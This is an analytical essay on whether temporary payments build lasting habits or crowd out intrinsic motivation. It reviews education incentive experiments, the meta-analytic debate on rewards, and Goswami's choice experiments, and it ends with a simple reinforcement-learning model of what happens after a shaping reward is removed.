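Suppose that for one term a school pays one class to revise for three hours a week instead of two, while a second class keeps revising for two hours. The extra work puts the paid class 10 points ahead by the end of the term. In each later term, forgetting reduces the remaining lead by 30%.

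| | Before | End of paid term | One term later | Two terms later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly revision, paid class | 2 hours | 3 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Weekly revision, other class | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Test score, paid class | 50 | 60 | 57 | 55 |
| Test score, other class | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The persistence ratio for revision is 0, because every student went back to two hours as soon as the money stopped. For test scores it is 0.7 after one term and about 0.5 after two, so researchers who had only the scores might wrongly conclude that the payment had created a study habit.

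Now suppose that a fraction h of the extra revision continues after the payments. The lead then changes each term according to

next term's lead = 0.7 × this term's lead + 10h

If the habit survives in full, h is 1 and the lead grows from 10 points to 17, then 22, and eventually 33. If the lead stays at 10 points, h is 0.3, so most of the extra effort has gone. If students forgot nothing, a steady lead would mean that none of the extra effort had survived. Researchers rarely know how fast students forget, so they can't infer effort from scores. A growing lead would be better evidence of a lasting habit, but it could also come from a lasting skill, such as taking better notes.

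Schwab and Somerville (2022), in *Raising the Stakes for Online Learning*, tested retained knowledge in the laboratory. Participants watched four short educational videos and took a quiz on each. About a week later they took a surprise quiz, with new questions and no money for correct answers. They had little reason to study for it, so any advantage on this second quiz should reflect what they had learned in the first session.

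In the first experiment, with 106 young adults, people who earned 50 cents per correct answer did no better on either quiz than people who earned nothing. In the second, each participant earned money for two of the four videos and did better on those, both on the day and a week later. Schwab and Somerville suggest that money works better when people can compare it with no money. But participants may also have saved their attention for the paid videos, in which case the payment shifted learning from one topic to another without increasing the total. A school that paid only for mathematics would risk the same shift away from other subjects.

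### Rewards announced just before a test

Scores also depend on how hard students try during the test. Schwab and Somerville describe experiments by Steven Levitt and colleagues with over 6,000 pupils at low-performing schools near Chicago. Some pupils received $10 or $20 before a test and could keep it only if they improved on an earlier score, which raised their results. Promising the same money for improvement had mixed effects, and the researchers no longer found a significant effect when pupils had to wait a month for the reward, as we might expect if pupils are present-biased.

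These pupils heard about the money too late to study for the test, so the reward could change only how hard they worked during it. It could not have started a study habit, and a longer follow-up would not have shown one.

This result makes other experiments harder to interpret. If pupils try harder on a test that pays, part of their gain will disappear on the next unpaid test even if they have forgotten nothing. Pupils may therefore have kept more knowledge than a falling score suggests. Scores can also hold steady after pupils stop studying as hard.

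### Scholarships for girls in Kenya

Kremer, Miguel and Thornton (2009), in *Incentives to Learn*, studied a scholarship competition in 127 primary schools in two neighbouring Kenyan districts, Busia and Teso. A Dutch charity invited 64 of the schools, chosen at random, to take part. In each district, the top 15% of grade 6 girls in those schools won about $19 a year for two years to cover school fees and supplies, and received public recognition at a school assembly. Income per person was then around $400 a year. One year group competed in 2001 and the next in 2002.

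In the year they competed, girls in the scholarship schools scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than girls in the comparison schools. The gain was 0.25 in Busia and 0.01 in Teso. These figures leave out schools that withdrew or lacked earlier scores, and the withdrawals make the Teso result hard to interpret. In June 2001, lightning killed seven pupils at a Teso school where the charity ran a different project. Some people blamed the charity, and several schools withdrew from the study. Only 62% of the first group of girls in Teso's scholarship schools took the 2001 exam, compared with 76% in its comparison schools.

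The first group of girls sat exams again in 2002, when they could no longer win anything. Across both districts they were 0.12 standard deviations ahead, which could be chance (p = 0.12). In Busia they were 0.24 ahead, and in February 2003 they were still 0.19 ahead. IPA, which carried out the research, reports in its summary *Girls Scholarship Program in Kenya* that pupils from the scholarship schools still had higher scores five years after the programme.

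Kremer and colleagues take the later scores as a sign of real learning rather than cramming or cheating, which seems right, at least for Busia. But they did not measure whether the girls were still studying harder. Their results on attendance and study habits cover girls who were competing at the time, and even their effort had changed little. Attendance rose by about 3 percentage points among girls in Busia and hardly at all across the two districts together, and students in scholarship schools reported doing no more homework than students elsewhere.

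Much of the gain probably came from better teacher attendance. In Busia, teachers' attendance rose by 7 percentage points, which halved their absences. Boys there gained 0.15 standard deviations, although they couldn't win a scholarship. Using an estimate from rural India, Kremer and colleagues calculate that better teacher attendance could explain a little under half of the girls' gain in Busia and almost all of the boys'.

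The rise in teacher attendance also complicates the follow-up. The researchers recorded it during 2002, when the second group was competing and the first group's competition was over. Teachers often taught several grades, so girls in the first group may have had better teaching that year because the programme was still running for girls in a lower grade. The first year's winners were also still receiving their grants. The 2002 scores therefore don't cleanly measure what lasts after a reward ends.

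Kremer and colleagues also found no sign that the competition had damaged girls' attitudes to school. But they surveyed the girls while they were still competing, so they could not have detected a loss of interest that began only after the prize was gone.

### First-year grades at a Canadian university

Angrist, Lang and Oreopoulos (2009), in *Incentives and Services for College Achievement*, report gains among women that lasted into the year after the rewards. The experiment covered students who entered one campus of a large Canadian university in 2005, except those with the best school grades. The researchers randomly offered 250 students support, in the form of advice from older students and study groups that taught skills such as note-taking and preparing for tests. They offered another 250 money for reaching a target grade average, usually C$1,000 for a modest target and C$5,000 for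 a harder one. They offered both the support and the money to a further 150, and the remaining 1,006 were controls. The support and rewards lasted only for the first year.

The table gives each group's grade point average, on a scale from 0 to 4, relative to controls of the same sex.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Women, support only | 0.00 | +0.09 |
| Women, money only | +0.04 | +0.03 |
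| Women, both | +0.24 | +0.28 |
| Men, support only | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Men, money only | −0.14 | −0.08 |
| Men, both | +0.02 | −0.17 |

Only the two figures for women offered both are distinguishable from zero. Their persistence ratio is 1.13, so the effect did not fade, although the 95% interval for the second-year gain is wide, from 0.07 to 0.48. Dropout does not explain the lasting gain. When Angrist and colleagues counted everyone, women offered both were still about 10 percentage points less likely than controls to be on academic probation or to have left.

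The effect of money alone had faded before the payments ended. In the autumn term, women offered only money earned grades 2.6 points higher than the control group's on a 100-point scale, but by the end of the first year their grade average was no longer clearly higher.

The researchers conclude that the women had improved their study habits or skills, although they measured second-year grades, credits and academic standing rather than hours of study. Their conclusion is more plausible here than in Kenya, because second-year courses cover new material, so remembering facts from the first year should help less. The award money itself probably didn't cause the second-year improvement, since about a fifth of the women in each of the money-only and combined groups won an award, but only the combined group did better that year.

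If so, the money may have worked mainly by getting students to use the support. About 43% of students offered both money and support contacted an adviser or attended a study group, compared with 26% of those offered support alone. Among students offered both, 53% of women used the support, compared with 29% of men. On this account, payments only have to last until students have learned how to study, and needn't create a habit of working long hours.

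Caution is warranted because the combined group was small and its second-year gain, with men and women pooled, was only 0.07, which chance could easily explain. Angrist and colleagues did have earlier evidence that women respond more to such programmes, so they had a reason to analyse women separately beyond searching for a subgroup with a good result. But in a later experiment at a Canadian commuter college, reported in *When Opportunity Knocks, Who Answers?*, Angrist, Oreopoulos and Williams combined advice from older students with cash for every grade point above 70 and found no significant effect on overall grade averages.

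Both the Kenyan and the Canadian schemes rewarded results. Schools can instead pay for effort, as Roland Fryer did when he paid pupils in Dallas to read books. Schwab and Somerville write that his experiments in Chicago, Dallas and New York, some of which paid for grades or test results, had little if any significant influence on academic performance. A reading test would not show whether pupils kept reading. Researchers would have to count the books they read the following year.

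### Attendance rewards in Ahmedabad

Visaria, Dehejia and colleagues (2016) point out in *Unintended consequences of rewards for student attendance* that few education experiments have followed students after the rewards ended. They mention one exception, an American high-school programme that combined rewards with mentoring. Its benefits shrank over five years and, as in Canada, lasted for young women but not for young men.

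Their own experiment measured effort directly, in 68 third-grade classes that a charity ran in the slums of Ahmedabad in western India. Investigators made six unannounced visits over the 2011–12 school year and recorded which of 799 sampled children were present. In randomly chosen classes, children who attended more than 85% of school days over a 39-day period earned two pencils and an animal-shaped eraser. These classes also had a public attendance chart and heard a short speech about why attendance mattered, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the prize.

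During the reward period, the scheme raised attendance by 7.4 percentage points. The effect was +1.4 points a month after it ended and −3.4 points after two months. Neither later estimate is distinguishable from zero, but both are imprecise. The 95% interval at one month runs from about −6 to +9 points, so the whole gain could have lasted that long.

The gain in attendance was small. Visaria and colleagues put it at 3.9 extra days per child, but 7.4% of 39 days is 2.9 days, and the daily attendance records show a difference of only about 4 percentage points, or a day and a half. Few people would expect a gain that small to create a habit or add much knowledge.

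The effect after the reward ended differed between children who were present at the first visit, months before the scheme began, and those who were absent. Among the 596 who were present, the reward raised attendance by 6.7 points while it lasted, and two months after it ended they attended as often as similar children in the control classes. Among the 203 who were absent, the researchers estimate that the reward lowered attendance two months after it ended by 13.9 points.

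One absence is a crude measure of low motivation. A child who attends nine days out of ten has a one in ten chance of missing any particular visit. The children in the absent group did attend less often later in the year, but many of them probably attended fairly regularly and had missed a day.

The estimate also depends heavily on attendance before the reward. This table shows the rounded percentage of the absent group who were present at later visits.

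| | Two autumn visits, average | During reward | One month after | Two months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control classes (108 children) | 66.2 | 68.5 | 63.0 | 68.5 |
| Reward classes (95 children) | 76.8 | 88.4 | 75.8 | 65.3 |
| Difference | +10.6 | +19.9 | +12.8 | −3.3 |
| Difference minus the autumn difference | 0 | +9.3 | +2.2 | −13.9 |

Two months after the reward, children in the reward classes were only 3.3 points less likely to be at school than those in the control classes. The researchers' estimate is a drop of 13.9 points because they also subtract the 10.6-point lead the reward classes had in the autumn, before anyone had heard of the scheme. This correction is right if the lead reflected a lasting difference between the children. If it was partly luck on two particular days, it would have shrunk without any reward, and the estimate would wrongly include that shrinkage as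 harm. The true effect probably lies between −3.3 and −13.9 points.

Even the larger figure only just passes the usual significance test, and the other three estimates for the two groups after the reward ended are close to zero. The published standard errors give a p-value of roughly 0.08 for the difference between the two groups at the last visit, so it isn't clear that the reward affected them differently. The delay is also odd, because one might expect a loss of motivation to appear in the first month. A habit could have masked the loss at first and then worn off, but two visits with so few children are weak evidence for that.

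The test scores fit the pessimistic interpretation better. Among children who had been absent at the first visit, those in the reward classes scored 0.59 standard deviations lower than those in the control classes on an independent mathematics and science test that March. The lower scores came mostly from the harder questions. The reward had no detectable effect on the other children's scores.

But 0.59 standard deviations is too large to be a credible effect of missed lessons. Kremer and colleagues cite evidence that an extra year of primary school in Kenya is worth about one standard deviation. On that scale, the Indian children would have lost more than half a year's learning, but Visaria and colleagues estimate that they missed about eight more days of school, some of them possibly after the test. The children may have put less effort into the test, or chance may have exaggerated the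 difference, since only 152 of them had scores. It is also somewhat unclear which children belong in this group, because the researchers classify 571 of the 584 tested children by attendance but say that attendance data were missing for 276. They report similar results for the 308 with complete data.

The evidence that these children lost interest in their lessons is thin. Liking for mathematics fell significantly only among 60 children who were absent at both the first and the last visit. Since the reward may have affected who was absent at the last visit, comparing only children absent then could itself create a difference. Among all the children absent at the first visit, liking for mathematics and science did not change significantly. These children were also more pessimistic about how well a child would do on a difficult sum, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale, but this can't be a reaction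 to losing the reward, because the researchers collected those answers while it was still on offer.

Discouragement is another possible explanation, because only 45% of children in the reward classes reached the target and won the prize. Visaria and colleagues report that the later fall in attendance was concentrated among children who missed the target, at 16.8 points (p = 0.059). This comparison is less informative than it looks, because children who miss a target despite a reward are probably less keen on school than children who miss it when no reward is offered.

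Evidence on whether rewards help weaker students is mixed. Schwab and Somerville describe an experiment in Amsterdam that paid university students for passing all their first-year exams. The payments helped the more able students and harmed the less able. In Kenya, girls in the bottom quarter had only a 3% chance of a scholarship. Their scores still rose during the competition by about as much as the average girl's, though the estimate for them is imprecise.

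How a school should design a reward depends on whether the Indian children were discouraged by failing to win or found school less appealing because of the reward itself. If they were discouraged, the school could ask each child to improve on her own record, which would put the prize within reach of children who often miss school. Visaria and colleagues considered individual targets but thought they would be hard to administer and for nine-year-olds to follow. If the reward itself made school less appealing, easier targets would not help, and might do harm by getting more children to attend to earn an eraser.

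## Whether rewards reduce the motivation people already had

Most of the schemes described so far paid people for something they rarely did. Critics of rewards usually have a different person in mind, such as a girl who reads every evening for pleasure until her school starts paying pupils for each book. They fear that when the payments end, she will read less than she did before they began. Their argument has four steps:

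1. She already enjoys reading.
2. The reward changes why she thinks she reads, or how enjoyable she thinks reading is.
3. That change outlasts the reward.
4. She therefore ends up reading less than if the school had never paid her.

Even if she loses some of her enjoyment, a new habit could offset the loss. If she stops reading for a week after the last payment, she may have lost interest, or she may just want a rest, which is easy to mistake for crowding out. Psychologists have argued for fifty years about how to interpret such drops.

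### The puzzle and drawing experiments

The research began in 1971, when Edward Deci gave college students a three-dimensional puzzle called Soma. Students in the paid group worked on four versions and earned $1 for each they solved within the time limit. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) reviews this experiment and those that followed it.

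Researchers in this field usually measure intrinsic motivation with a free-choice period. After the rewards have clearly ended, they leave each participant free to continue the task or do something else, and record how much of the task she does. Someone who keeps working on a puzzle with nothing to gain presumably enjoys it. Deci found that the money had reduced the students' motivation. In another study in the same article, he offered praise instead of money, and motivation rose.

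Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett found a similar loss among preschool children in 1973. They promised some children a "good player" award for drawing and gave others a surprise award. The promised award reduced the children's interest in drawing, but the surprise award did not (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 2001, *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*). The children therefore lost interest because they expected a prize while drawing, not simply because they received one. Later experiments support this. Across nine of them, the average effect of surprise rewards on free-choice behaviour was almost exactly zero.

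### Three ways a reward could reduce interest

Lepper and his colleagues explained their result by self-perception, the idea that people partly work out what they like by observing what they do. A child who draws without a reward can conclude that she likes drawing. If she draws for an award, she has another explanation for her behaviour and may attribute less of it to her own interest.

Young children inspired this explanation, but as Deci and colleagues recount, later research indicated that they don't reason this way about causes, even though rewards reduce their interest too. Lepper and his colleagues then proposed that children learn a simpler rule from experience, that when adults offer a reward for something, it is probably boring.

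Deci and Richard Ryan instead emphasise autonomy, the feeling of acting by choice. In their cognitive evaluation theory, a reward can reduce intrinsic motivation by making people feel controlled, or increase it by making them feel competent. The best evidence for the theory comes from experiments on praise, because no prize complicates the results. In one, some participants were told only how well they had scored, while others were told "Excellent, you should keep up the good work", which pressured them to continue. Across five such studies, informative praise raised intrinsic motivation by 0.66 standard deviations and controlling praise lowered it by 0.44.

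The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole proposed a third mechanism in 2003, in which people take the reward as a sign that the task is unpleasant. Suppose half of a school's clubs are dull, and the school offers prizes for attending 80% of the dull clubs and 20% of the enjoyable ones. A new pupil who hears that there is a prize for attending a club should raise her estimate of the chance that it is dull from 50% to 80%. A pupil who has already attended for a month knows what the club is like, so she learns little from the prize.

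Rewards may therefore reduce motivation through signalling mainly when an activity is unfamiliar, and through self-perception and autonomy when people already enjoy it. Under all three mechanisms, larger rewards should reduce motivation more, as Goswami (2016) points out in *The Dynamic Effect of Incentives on Post-Reward Task Engagement*. This prediction later proved useful for testing the mechanisms.

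### The dispute over the pooled experiments

In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled the available experiments and concluded that rewards do not, overall, reduce intrinsic motivation. They said teachers had no reason to resist incentive systems and recommended abandoning cognitive evaluation theory. Two years later, Cameron and Robert Eisenberger called the damage from rewards largely a myth. Deci, Koestner and Ryan replied in 1999 with a meta-analysis of 128 experiments that concluded the opposite.

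The most recent large review is Lehtivuori (2023), *When Do Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Intrinsic Motivation?*, which draws on 158 articles. Of these, 125 report a total of 142 laboratory experiments, and the rest of the evidence comes from surveys of people at work. The table compares the three reviews' estimates of the effect of rewards on free-choice behaviour, in standard deviations. Some of the figures for Cameron and Pierce come from the 1996 article, which regrouped the same studies.

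| Reward | Cameron and Pierce | Deci and colleagues | Lehtivuori |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | +0.38 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| All money, prizes and awards | −0.21 | −0.34 | −0.39 |
| For working on the task | −0.29 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| For completing the task | −0.12 | −0.36 | −0.48 |
| For doing the task well | −0.13 | −0.28 | −0.24 |

An effect of −0.40 means that the average rewarded participant did less of the task than about two-thirds of the unrewarded participants.

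Although the two sides reached different conclusions, both found that praise increases free-choice behaviour and that money and prizes reduce it. Cameron and Pierce found no overall effect because they averaged the effects of both kinds of reward, and such an average mostly reflects how many studies of each kind exist. Deci and colleagues calculated a significant overall effect of −0.24, but they describe calculating one as in a sense meaningless.

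Cameron and Pierce disagreed with Deci and colleagues mainly about rewards for completing a task or doing it well, the kinds that schools and employers use most. Cameron and Pierce's estimates for these rewards were small and not statistically significant, but they had only eight experiments of each type. Deci and colleagues had 20 on rewards for completing a task and 32 on rewards for doing it well, including unpublished dissertations.

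Some of Cameron and Pierce's choices were also poor. For one experiment, they used a control group in which the experimenter had avoided eye contact with young children and ignored their attempts to talk. The original researchers had called this group an unsuitable comparison. These children later showed unusually little interest in the task, which made the rewarded children look motivated by comparison.

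Dull tasks probably don't explain why the reviews disagreed. Critics also complained that Cameron and Pierce had mixed dull tasks with interesting ones, since a reward can hardly reduce someone's enjoyment of a task she never enjoyed. But when Deci and colleagues added the dull tasks to their own analysis, every significant loss in free-choice behaviour remained.

Deci and Ryan were defending their own theory, which is a reason for caution. However, they published a table of every coding decision on which they differed from Cameron and Pierce, and they counted an effect as zero when an article gave too little data, which made their averages smaller. Lehtivuori's review found similar figures, but it is only partly independent because it follows their method and presumably includes many of the same experiments. It also leaves out unpublished work, which could exaggerate the effects if experiments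 without a significant result were harder to publish.

It seems safe to conclude that promising people money or prizes for an interesting task makes them do less of it afterwards, when they are free to choose what to do. It is doubtful that they also like it less. In the 1999 review, money and prizes lowered people's ratings of how interesting the task was by only 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect on their behaviour. Lehtivuori found few clear effects on ratings, and rewards for doing well raised them slightly, by 0.11.

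If rewards reduce motivation by leading people to believe they don't enjoy a task, their ratings of the task should fall. If they don't, a short questionnaire may have missed the change, or people may stop for a reason other than lost interest. In the second case, the free-choice period doesn't measure what researchers have assumed it does.

### Why performance during a reward is a different question

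A 2014 meta-analysis by Christopher Cerasoli and colleagues examines how intrinsic motivation and incentives relate to performance. It can't settle the dispute over crowding out, because it concerns performance while the incentives are present. A worker may try harder for a bonus while losing interest in the job, and the loss would become visible only after the bonus ended.

According to Deci and colleagues, an earlier and much smaller review by Uco Wiersma found that rewards raised performance by 0.34 standard deviations while they were available and lowered free-choice behaviour by 0.50 afterwards.

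The workplace surveys in Lehtivuori's review have the same limitation, since most employees are still receiving their pay when they answer. On average, performance-based pay was almost uncorrelated with intrinsic motivation (0.05), though the results varied greatly between workplaces. Where employees saw the pay as a way to control them, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.10). Employees who dislike their jobs may be more likely to see their pay that way, so the pay may not have caused the difference.

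### How long the drop lasts

A free-choice period typically measures behaviour only once, soon after the reward ends. It may not distinguish someone who has given up on the puzzle for good from someone who will return to it in five minutes. In work published in 2017, Goswami and Oleg Urminsky therefore asked people to choose repeatedly.

The participants, all online workers, made 30 choices between a 30-second maths problem and a 30-second video. The problem was to find the two numbers in a grid of twelve that added up to 10, and the video was an entertaining television advertisement. A separate group had rated both activities above the midpoint for interest and enjoyment, giving the maths 6.0 out of 9 and the videos 6.6.

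The first eight choices were unpaid. In the next ten, a randomly chosen group earned 5 cents for each correct answer. The last twelve were unpaid again. The paid group knew beforehand that the money would last for only one round, so its end shouldn't have disappointed them. They didn't know how many choices or rounds there would be, which made it hard to plan to postpone rest until later.

In the first experiment, with 77 people, the paid group chose maths 88% of the time while they were earning, against 61% in the control group. On the first choice after the money stopped, 53% of the paid group chose maths, against 72% of the controls. This gap is what crowding out would produce, but it did not last. Over the whole final round, the paid group chose maths 66% of the time and the control group 65%.

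Goswami then pooled ten experiments, with 1,098 participants, to trace the recovery. The table shows the paid group's lead over the control group at each choice, in percentage points. The estimates are the midpoints of the published intervals.

| Choice after payment ended | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 6th | 8th | 12th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid group's lead | −15 | −9 | −4 | 0 | +4 | +5 | +6 |
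| 95% interval | −20 to −11 | −13 to −5 | −8 to 0 | −4 to +4 | 0 to +8 | +1 to +9 | +2 to +11 |

The drop lasted about three choices, or a minute and a half. After that, the paid group chose maths as often as the controls, and by the end slightly more often.

The curve reflects people turning away from maths and then coming back to it. Among people who initially fell below their own starting level, 34% of the paid group finished above it, compared with 13% of the controls. The average alone couldn't show this, because the same curve would appear if some people gave up maths for good and others grew keener.

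The drop was also small compared with the earlier gain. While the money was available, the paid group chose maths about nine times out of ten and the controls about six, a gain of three problems per person. The three low choices afterwards reduced that gain by about 0.3 of a problem. The persistence ratio depends on when researchers measure it. It is about −0.5 at the first choice, roughly 0.03 over the whole final round and about 0.2 over the last six choices.

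The final round lasted only six minutes, though, so it can't show what people do over the following weeks. The participants also received a fee for taking part, and they may have seen the maths as work from the start, which would have left less intrinsic motivation for a bonus to reduce.

There is also evidence that the loss can last longer in children. Deci and colleagues grouped the experiments on children by when researchers measured free-choice behaviour: immediately, a few days later, or at least a week later. The average effect was between −0.40 and −0.53 in all three groups and, if anything, was largest after a week or more. A wish for a short break can't explain a difference that remains after a week.

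That comparison uses different experiments at each interval, so it doesn't follow the same children over time, and a week is still short compared with the exercise trials. But Goswami's claim that the drop is momentary is based only on adults doing one kind of task. The most natural reading of the two findings is that children can lose interest for at least a week or so, and that much of the loss in experiments on adults may have been temporary.

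### What causes the drop

Lost interest is only one possible reason people turned to the videos when the money stopped. They may have resented the loss of autonomy or been tired. An unpaid problem may have seemed less worthwhile after several paid ones. Goswami proposes that people try to balance effort and leisure, and so feel entitled to a break after working harder than usual for a modest payment. He varied the experiment to separate these explanations.

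| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lost interest | A larger payment causes a larger and more lasting drop | No drop after the largest payment |
| Contrast with the paid rounds | A larger payment causes a larger drop | No drop after the largest payment |
| Fatigue | People who did equal work show an equal drop | A drop after 5 cents a problem, none after 50 cents |
| Lost autonomy | Letting people choose their next activity reduces the drop | The drop remains |
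| Wanting a break | An easy break removes the drop | The drop disappears |

In the most informative variation, groups earned 1, 5 or 50 cents a problem, and the 50-cent group learned that earlier participants had received only 5. The 5-cent and 50-cent groups both chose maths 89% of the time while they were earning, so they did equal work. On the first unpaid choice, 45% of the 5-cent group chose maths, compared with 56% of the controls and 63% of the 50-cent group.

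Over the whole final round, the 50-cent group chose maths 74% of the time, against 60% in the 5-cent group and 53% among the controls. Lost interest, signalling or contrast would have produced the opposite pattern. The two paid groups had practised the same amount, so neither simple fatigue nor a larger habit stock can explain the difference between them. Goswami suggests that a generous payment gives people pleasant associations with the task.

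That result may not hold outside the laboratory. The experiment had only about 60 people in each group, and at Google a larger payment made little difference to later gym visits. A field study that Goswami lists suggests the opposite. Patients with diabetes could enter a lottery if they monitored their condition each day. Three months after the lottery ended, 62% of those offered the smaller prizes were still keeping to the routine, compared with 35% of those offered prizes worth twice as much and 27% of the control group.

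People who had earned 5 cents for each video they watched and rated were as likely as their controls to choose a video once the payments ended (61% in both groups). Most theories of crowding out predict a bigger loss of motivation for the more enjoyable activity, yet only people paid for maths showed a drop. However, videos were already the more popular choice, so payment had less room to change what people did.

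To test whether a break would help, Goswami gave some participants a 90-second activity after the paid round, such as matching logos to brands. On the first choice after an assigned activity, which took little effort, 66% chose maths, much like the 63% of controls. When people first had to choose the activity's topic or product category, which gave them more autonomy but felt more effortful, only 48% chose maths. Autonomy theory would predict the opposite. Both groups waited equally long, so the extra 90 seconds can't explain the recovery either. But the difference between the two groups was only just significant (p = 0.049).

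In the most direct test of payment, a computer decided how much maths each of the 437 participants did in the middle round. Some had to do six problems out of ten and others nine, and half of each group earned money for correct answers. Payment made no detectable difference to what they chose next. With both workloads combined, the 95% interval for its effect runs from about 10 percentage points less maths to 5 points more, which rules out a drop as large as the 15 points in the pooled experiments. Workload did affect the next choice, with 42% of those who had done nine problems choosing maths, compared with 54% of those who had done six.

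This is good evidence that effort causes most of the drop, but weaker evidence against crowding out than it appears. Goswami had a computer assign the work, which may have kept the mechanisms he wanted to test from operating. Self-perception requires people to ask themselves why they chose to do something, and these participants hadn't chosen the work. The assignment also took away the unpaid group's autonomy, so they were a poor comparison for testing whether payment takes away autonomy.

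Some results don't fit his own explanation well either. People who did nine problems for nothing should have felt more entitled to a break than people who earned money for the same work, but both groups behaved alike. In another experiment, the final round offered spelling tasks instead of maths. People who had been paid for maths chose spelling about as often as the controls did, although a separate group had rated the two tasks as equally effortful. If they wanted a rest only from maths, that is hard to distinguish from boredom with maths, although boredom alone wouldn't explain why the 50-cent group kept going.

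Even if people avoid an activity only briefly after payments stop, a binding decision made during that time can have lasting consequences. When participants had to choose one activity for the entire final round, only 43% of those who had just finished earning chose maths, compared with 60% of the controls. Among those who had a 90-second break before choosing, 64% chose maths. A gym that offers a free trial might therefore do better to wait a little after the trial before asking people to join, although nobody knows how long that wait should be after a month of exercise.

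### When crowding out is likely

Whether rewards reduce motivation depends most on whether people enjoyed the activity to begin with. Deci and colleagues report on eleven experiments that tested rewards on both an interesting and a dull task. Rewards reduced free-choice behaviour by 0.68 standard deviations for the interesting tasks and raised it by 0.18 for the dull ones. The rise could be due to chance, but its 95% confidence interval excludes a fall of more than 0.03.

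Many of the activities that exercise and study payments reward are closer to the dull tasks. A student who never goes to the gym has little enjoyment of it to lose, so the gym trials, which found no clear crowding out, are weak evidence about people who already love to run. Similarly, very few people abstain from cigarettes because they enjoy abstaining, though a payment might still weaken their other reasons for quitting.

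When people earned a reward just for working on a task, free-choice behaviour fell by 0.43 standard deviations among children, about twice the drop of 0.21 among college students. Many children also enjoy reading, drawing and sport without payment, so schools have more reason to worry than employers who subsidise gym visits.

In the 1999 review, motivation fell most when people received less than the full reward, or none, because they had not done well enough. The average effect across six such experiments was −0.88. But people in these schemes also learned that they had done badly. In three experiments where the control group received the same negative feedback without any reward, there was no detectable difference between the groups (−0.03, 95% interval −0.37 to +0.31). The damage may therefore come from learning that one has done badly, which might also explain why attendance later fell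 among the Ahmedabad pupils who missed their target.

Clear cases of rewards reducing existing motivation are rare outside the laboratory. Goswami lists 18 field studies, almost all of them of adults, that measured behaviour after a temporary reward. Only two found a significant decline, and both measured it soon after the reward ended. In one, university students who could earn $10 for passing a test attempted two fewer questions than the controls on the next, unpaid test. In the other, the productivity of technicians at an Israeli semiconductor plant fell 13% below its normal level on the first day after a cash bonus ended. By contrast, workers signing people up at a street festival recruited 7% more people after losing a bonus than workers who had never had one.

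The list is weighted towards weight loss, medication and smoking, where there was little enjoyment for rewards to reduce, so it is weaker evidence about reading or sport. A school that wants to pay for reading should first find out how much each child already reads. The children who read every evening will collect most of the money and change their behaviour least, and they are also the ones whose enjoyment the payments could reduce.

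## What removing a reward does in AI training

Researchers can't observe a person's habit stock, so they infer it from gym visits or smoking tests. In reinforcement learning, developers write the rule that changes behaviour, so for a simple enough system we can calculate what happens after a reward ends.

What happens after a developer removes a shaping reward depends on whether training continues and, if so, on what investing still earns.

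| After the shaping reward ends | Prediction for investing |
|---|---|
| Training stops, with the weights frozen | Continues at the same rate |
| Training continues, and investing now only costs reward | Declines towards zero |
| Training continues, and investing doesn't affect the reward | No systematic change, though it may drift |
| Training continues, and investing pays for itself | Continues or increases |

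Frozen weights have no close human counterpart, because people keep learning from what they do. If the frozen system faces the same situations as in training, it invests as often as before. That isn't evidence of a habit, because the system would repeat its mistakes just as reliably.

### A policy with one adjustable number

Consider a policy that invests with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

where θ is its only weight. At θ = 0 the policy invests half the time, and a higher θ makes investing more likely. Training changes θ at the rate

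change in θ = p(1 − p)Δ

Here Δ is the advantage of investing, or how much more reward the agent counts if it invests than if it doesn't. The rule is a special case of a formula in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020). In that formula, each action's weight changes by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward.

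The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the policy invests half the time and about 0.02 when it invests 98% of the time. A policy that nearly always invests rarely tries the alternative, so training provides few comparisons between the two.

Suppose investing lowers reward by 1 now and raises it by 2 one step later, and the developer adds a subsidy of 1.5. For an agent that ignores the later step, Δ is −1 + 1.5 = +0.5 with the subsidy and −1 without it.

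The equation has an exact solution. Define

R = 2θ + e^θ − e^(−θ)

R is zero when p is 0.5, about 13 when p is 0.9 and about 57 when p is 0.98. As the policy trains, R changes at exactly the rate Δ, rising by 0.5 per time unit with the subsidy and falling by 1 per time unit without it. A policy at p = 0.9 when the subsidy ends therefore takes about 13 time units to fall to p = 0.5, and one at p = 0.98 takes about 57.

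| Time since the subsidy ended | 0 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investing, after shorter paid training | 90% | 69% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Investing, after longer paid training | 98% | 98% | 96% | 81% | 3% |

A developer who checked the second policy after 25 time units would probably conclude that the investment was permanent. Short follow-ups in the gym trials carry the same risk.

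Longer subsidised training delays extinction but doesn't prevent it. Starting from p = 0.1, the policy needs about 53 time units of subsidised training to reach 0.9 and about 140 to reach 0.98. The extra 87 units postpone the fall to p = 0.5 by only about 43. Phasing the subsidy out gradually has no special advantage. R adds up Δ over time, so two schedules with the same total subsidy over the same period produce the same policy.

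The probability of investing never reaches zero. Mei and colleagues prove that, under this kind of training, the gap between the policy's reward and the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, and no faster. Cutting a small remaining probability to a tenth therefore takes about ten times as much training. A new subsidy would not quickly revive the habit of investing. If the developer restored the subsidy after 100 time units, the policy with shorter paid training would need about 173 units to return to p = 0.5. It took 27 units the first time because it started from p = 0.1 rather than 0.01.

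In the human threshold model, practice made a gym visit less unpleasant, so enough paid visits could make the next one worthwhile without payment. In the training model, practice raises p but leaves Δ at −1, so there is no such threshold. There is also no sudden drop when the reward ends, because the policy changes only as further training adjusts θ. A student, by contrast, knows that her payments have stopped and can change her plans that day.

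### An agent that counts the later payoff

Now suppose the agent multiplies a reward one step away by a discount factor, γ, of 0.9. Without the subsidy, Δ is −1 + 0.9 × 2 = +0.8, so the agent keeps investing. In this example, any discount factor above 0.5 would keep it investing.

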